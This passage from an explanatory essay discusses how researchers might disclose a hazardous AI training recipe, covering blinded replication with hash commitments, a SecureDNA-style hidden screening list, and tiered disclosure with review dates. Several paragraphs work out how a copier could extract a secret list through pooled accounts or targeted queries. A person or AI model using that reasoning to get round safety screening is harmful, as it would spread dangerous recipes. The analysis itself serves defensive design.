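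Suppose the finder gives the essay-marking recipe to an outside team in confidence. The team trains four models with it and four with a harmless variation, for a total of $4,000. A colleague who doesn't know which is which then runs the test. There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, so the colleague has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four by luck. The team can publish the result without the recipe, and readers no longer have to rely on the finder's word.

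METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has access that could support checks like this, as do the assessors embedded at OpenAI. Their findings would be most convincing if the company could remove the recipe from their report but not their conclusion.

Few outsiders could afford to repeat a training run that cost $50 million. If the hazard arises in fine-tuning, they can start from a saved copy of the model and repeat only that cheaper stage. If it arises in pre-training, they may have to use smaller models, which might not show the same effect. They can also inspect the company's records and test its finished model. These checks could expose a hoax but might not reveal a mistake about the cause. A hash commitment is still worth making because it costs almost nothing, however expensive the experiment was.

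### Checking plans against a hidden list

Developers might not need to read a warning if they could check their training plans against a secret list of dangerous recipes. SecureDNA, a free system for companies that make DNA to order, does something similar. It compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences, while keeping the order secret from the people who run the list and the list secret from the company. Baum and colleagues describe the steps:

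1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers transform the disguised piece with a secret key. Each holds only part of the key, so no single one can do this alone.
4. The company's software removes the disguise, which leaves a hash that nobody can calculate without the keyservers' help.
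5. A database compares this with hashes of the dangerous sequences, made with the same key, and reports any match.

The keyservers also limit how many pieces each company can check, so nobody can discover the list by trying every possible sequence. There are 4<sup>30</sup> sequences of 30 letters, or about a billion billion. Even at a million queries a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years.

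The same design would protect the essay-marking recipe badly, because that recipe has only 100,000 combinations. A user allowed 1,000 queries a day could check them all in 100 days without training any models. With a limit of 20 a day, one user would need more than 13 years, but 50 cooperating accounts would again need only 100 days. Querying the hidden list would save a copier up to $50 million.

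Listing a whole class of plans would be worse. Suppose the list flags every plan that uses source C. A copier could submit ten plans, the first using option 1 for all five choices, the next using option 2 for all five, and so on. Exactly one plan would match. The copier could then change that plan one choice at a time to find which choice caused the match, using at most 15 queries in all.

The list's operators could add decoys. If the list held 99 harmless combinations and the dangerous one, a copier who found all 100 would have to train up to 100 models, which would cost up to $50,000. Careful developers who avoided everything on the list would lose only 0.1% of their options. Adding more decoys would make copying more expensive but would also rule out more options for careful developers.

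Real training plans have far more than 100,000 possible versions, but they lack a standard form. DNA has four letters, while a training plan may include computer code, millions of documents and settings that engineers change during the run. A hash matches only if the input is identical. When Babbush and colleagues switched from hashing a processed version of each circuit file to hashing the file itself, the published hashes changed even though the circuits had not. A developer who reworded one document in a dangerous dataset would get no match. The operators could instead sort plans into broad categories, but that would leave few enough combinations for a copier to try them all.

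SecureDNA catches altered sequences by adding predicted variants of some hazards to its list, but nobody can yet reliably predict which variants of a training recipe are still dangerous.

Limits on queries can also fail. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that a corrupt keyserver could pose as an honest company and use up that company's query allowance to probe the list. SecureDNA has since fixed the weakness. Its team told Sherman and colleagues that they relied mainly on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and that keeping the list secret was not very important because public documents already describe most known hazards. A list of training recipes would need more protection because most of the hazards on it would not be publicly known.

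A malicious developer with their own computers could skip the check. DNA screening has the same gap, because anyone can buy a DNA synthesizer for less than $50,000. A hidden list would therefore work better for companies that fine-tune models for customers than for developers who do all their own training. It might also show when several laboratories had found the same hazard, because identical entries would produce identical hashes.

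### Who decides, and for how long

In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed four levels of disclosure. The table applies them to the essay-marking recipe.

| Level | What researchers release | In the essay-marking example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | The class, symptoms, test and safe alternative |
| Public with redactions | The same material without the dangerous details | A full report of the experiment with four of the five choices removed |
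| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | The complete recipe, to a team that will repeat the experiment |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the rest later | A hash of the recipe and a date for reconsidering its release |

A finder could use several of these disclosure levels at once. Biologists have already tried controlled access with AI-designed toxins. The proposal adds rules about who may withhold something and how others can object. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to agree on the decision. They would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level of disclosure they had chosen, and when they would reconsider. Their names would appear in a public log. Anyone could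 challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

The date for reconsidering the restriction may be the most valuable part of the warning. US agencies have to renew secrecy orders every year, yet they lift very few. A finder could instead have the restriction end on that date unless a reviewer gives a new reason to keep it.

Scheduled reviews alone are not enough. A yearly review of Google's secret circuit would have come about ten months after Schrottenloher published his. The reviewers should also meet if someone else publishes the recipe, if a good test becomes available or if the search becomes much cheaper. If the cost of each trial halved every year, the $4 million search would cost $125,000 after five years.

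Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but warn against relying on secrecy as the main defence. According to Trail of Bits, software companies commonly wait 30 days after releasing a fix before they publish the details of a flaw. A training recipe has no fix to release, so the waiting period might instead begin when developers receive a reliable test.

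Automatic release would be risky for a misuse hazard, because nobody can take back a published recipe and it may still be dangerous years later. The finder could instead set different rules for different parts of the warning. The class and symptoms would become public on a fixed date unless reviewers objected, while the recipe would stay secret until the reviewers decided to release it.
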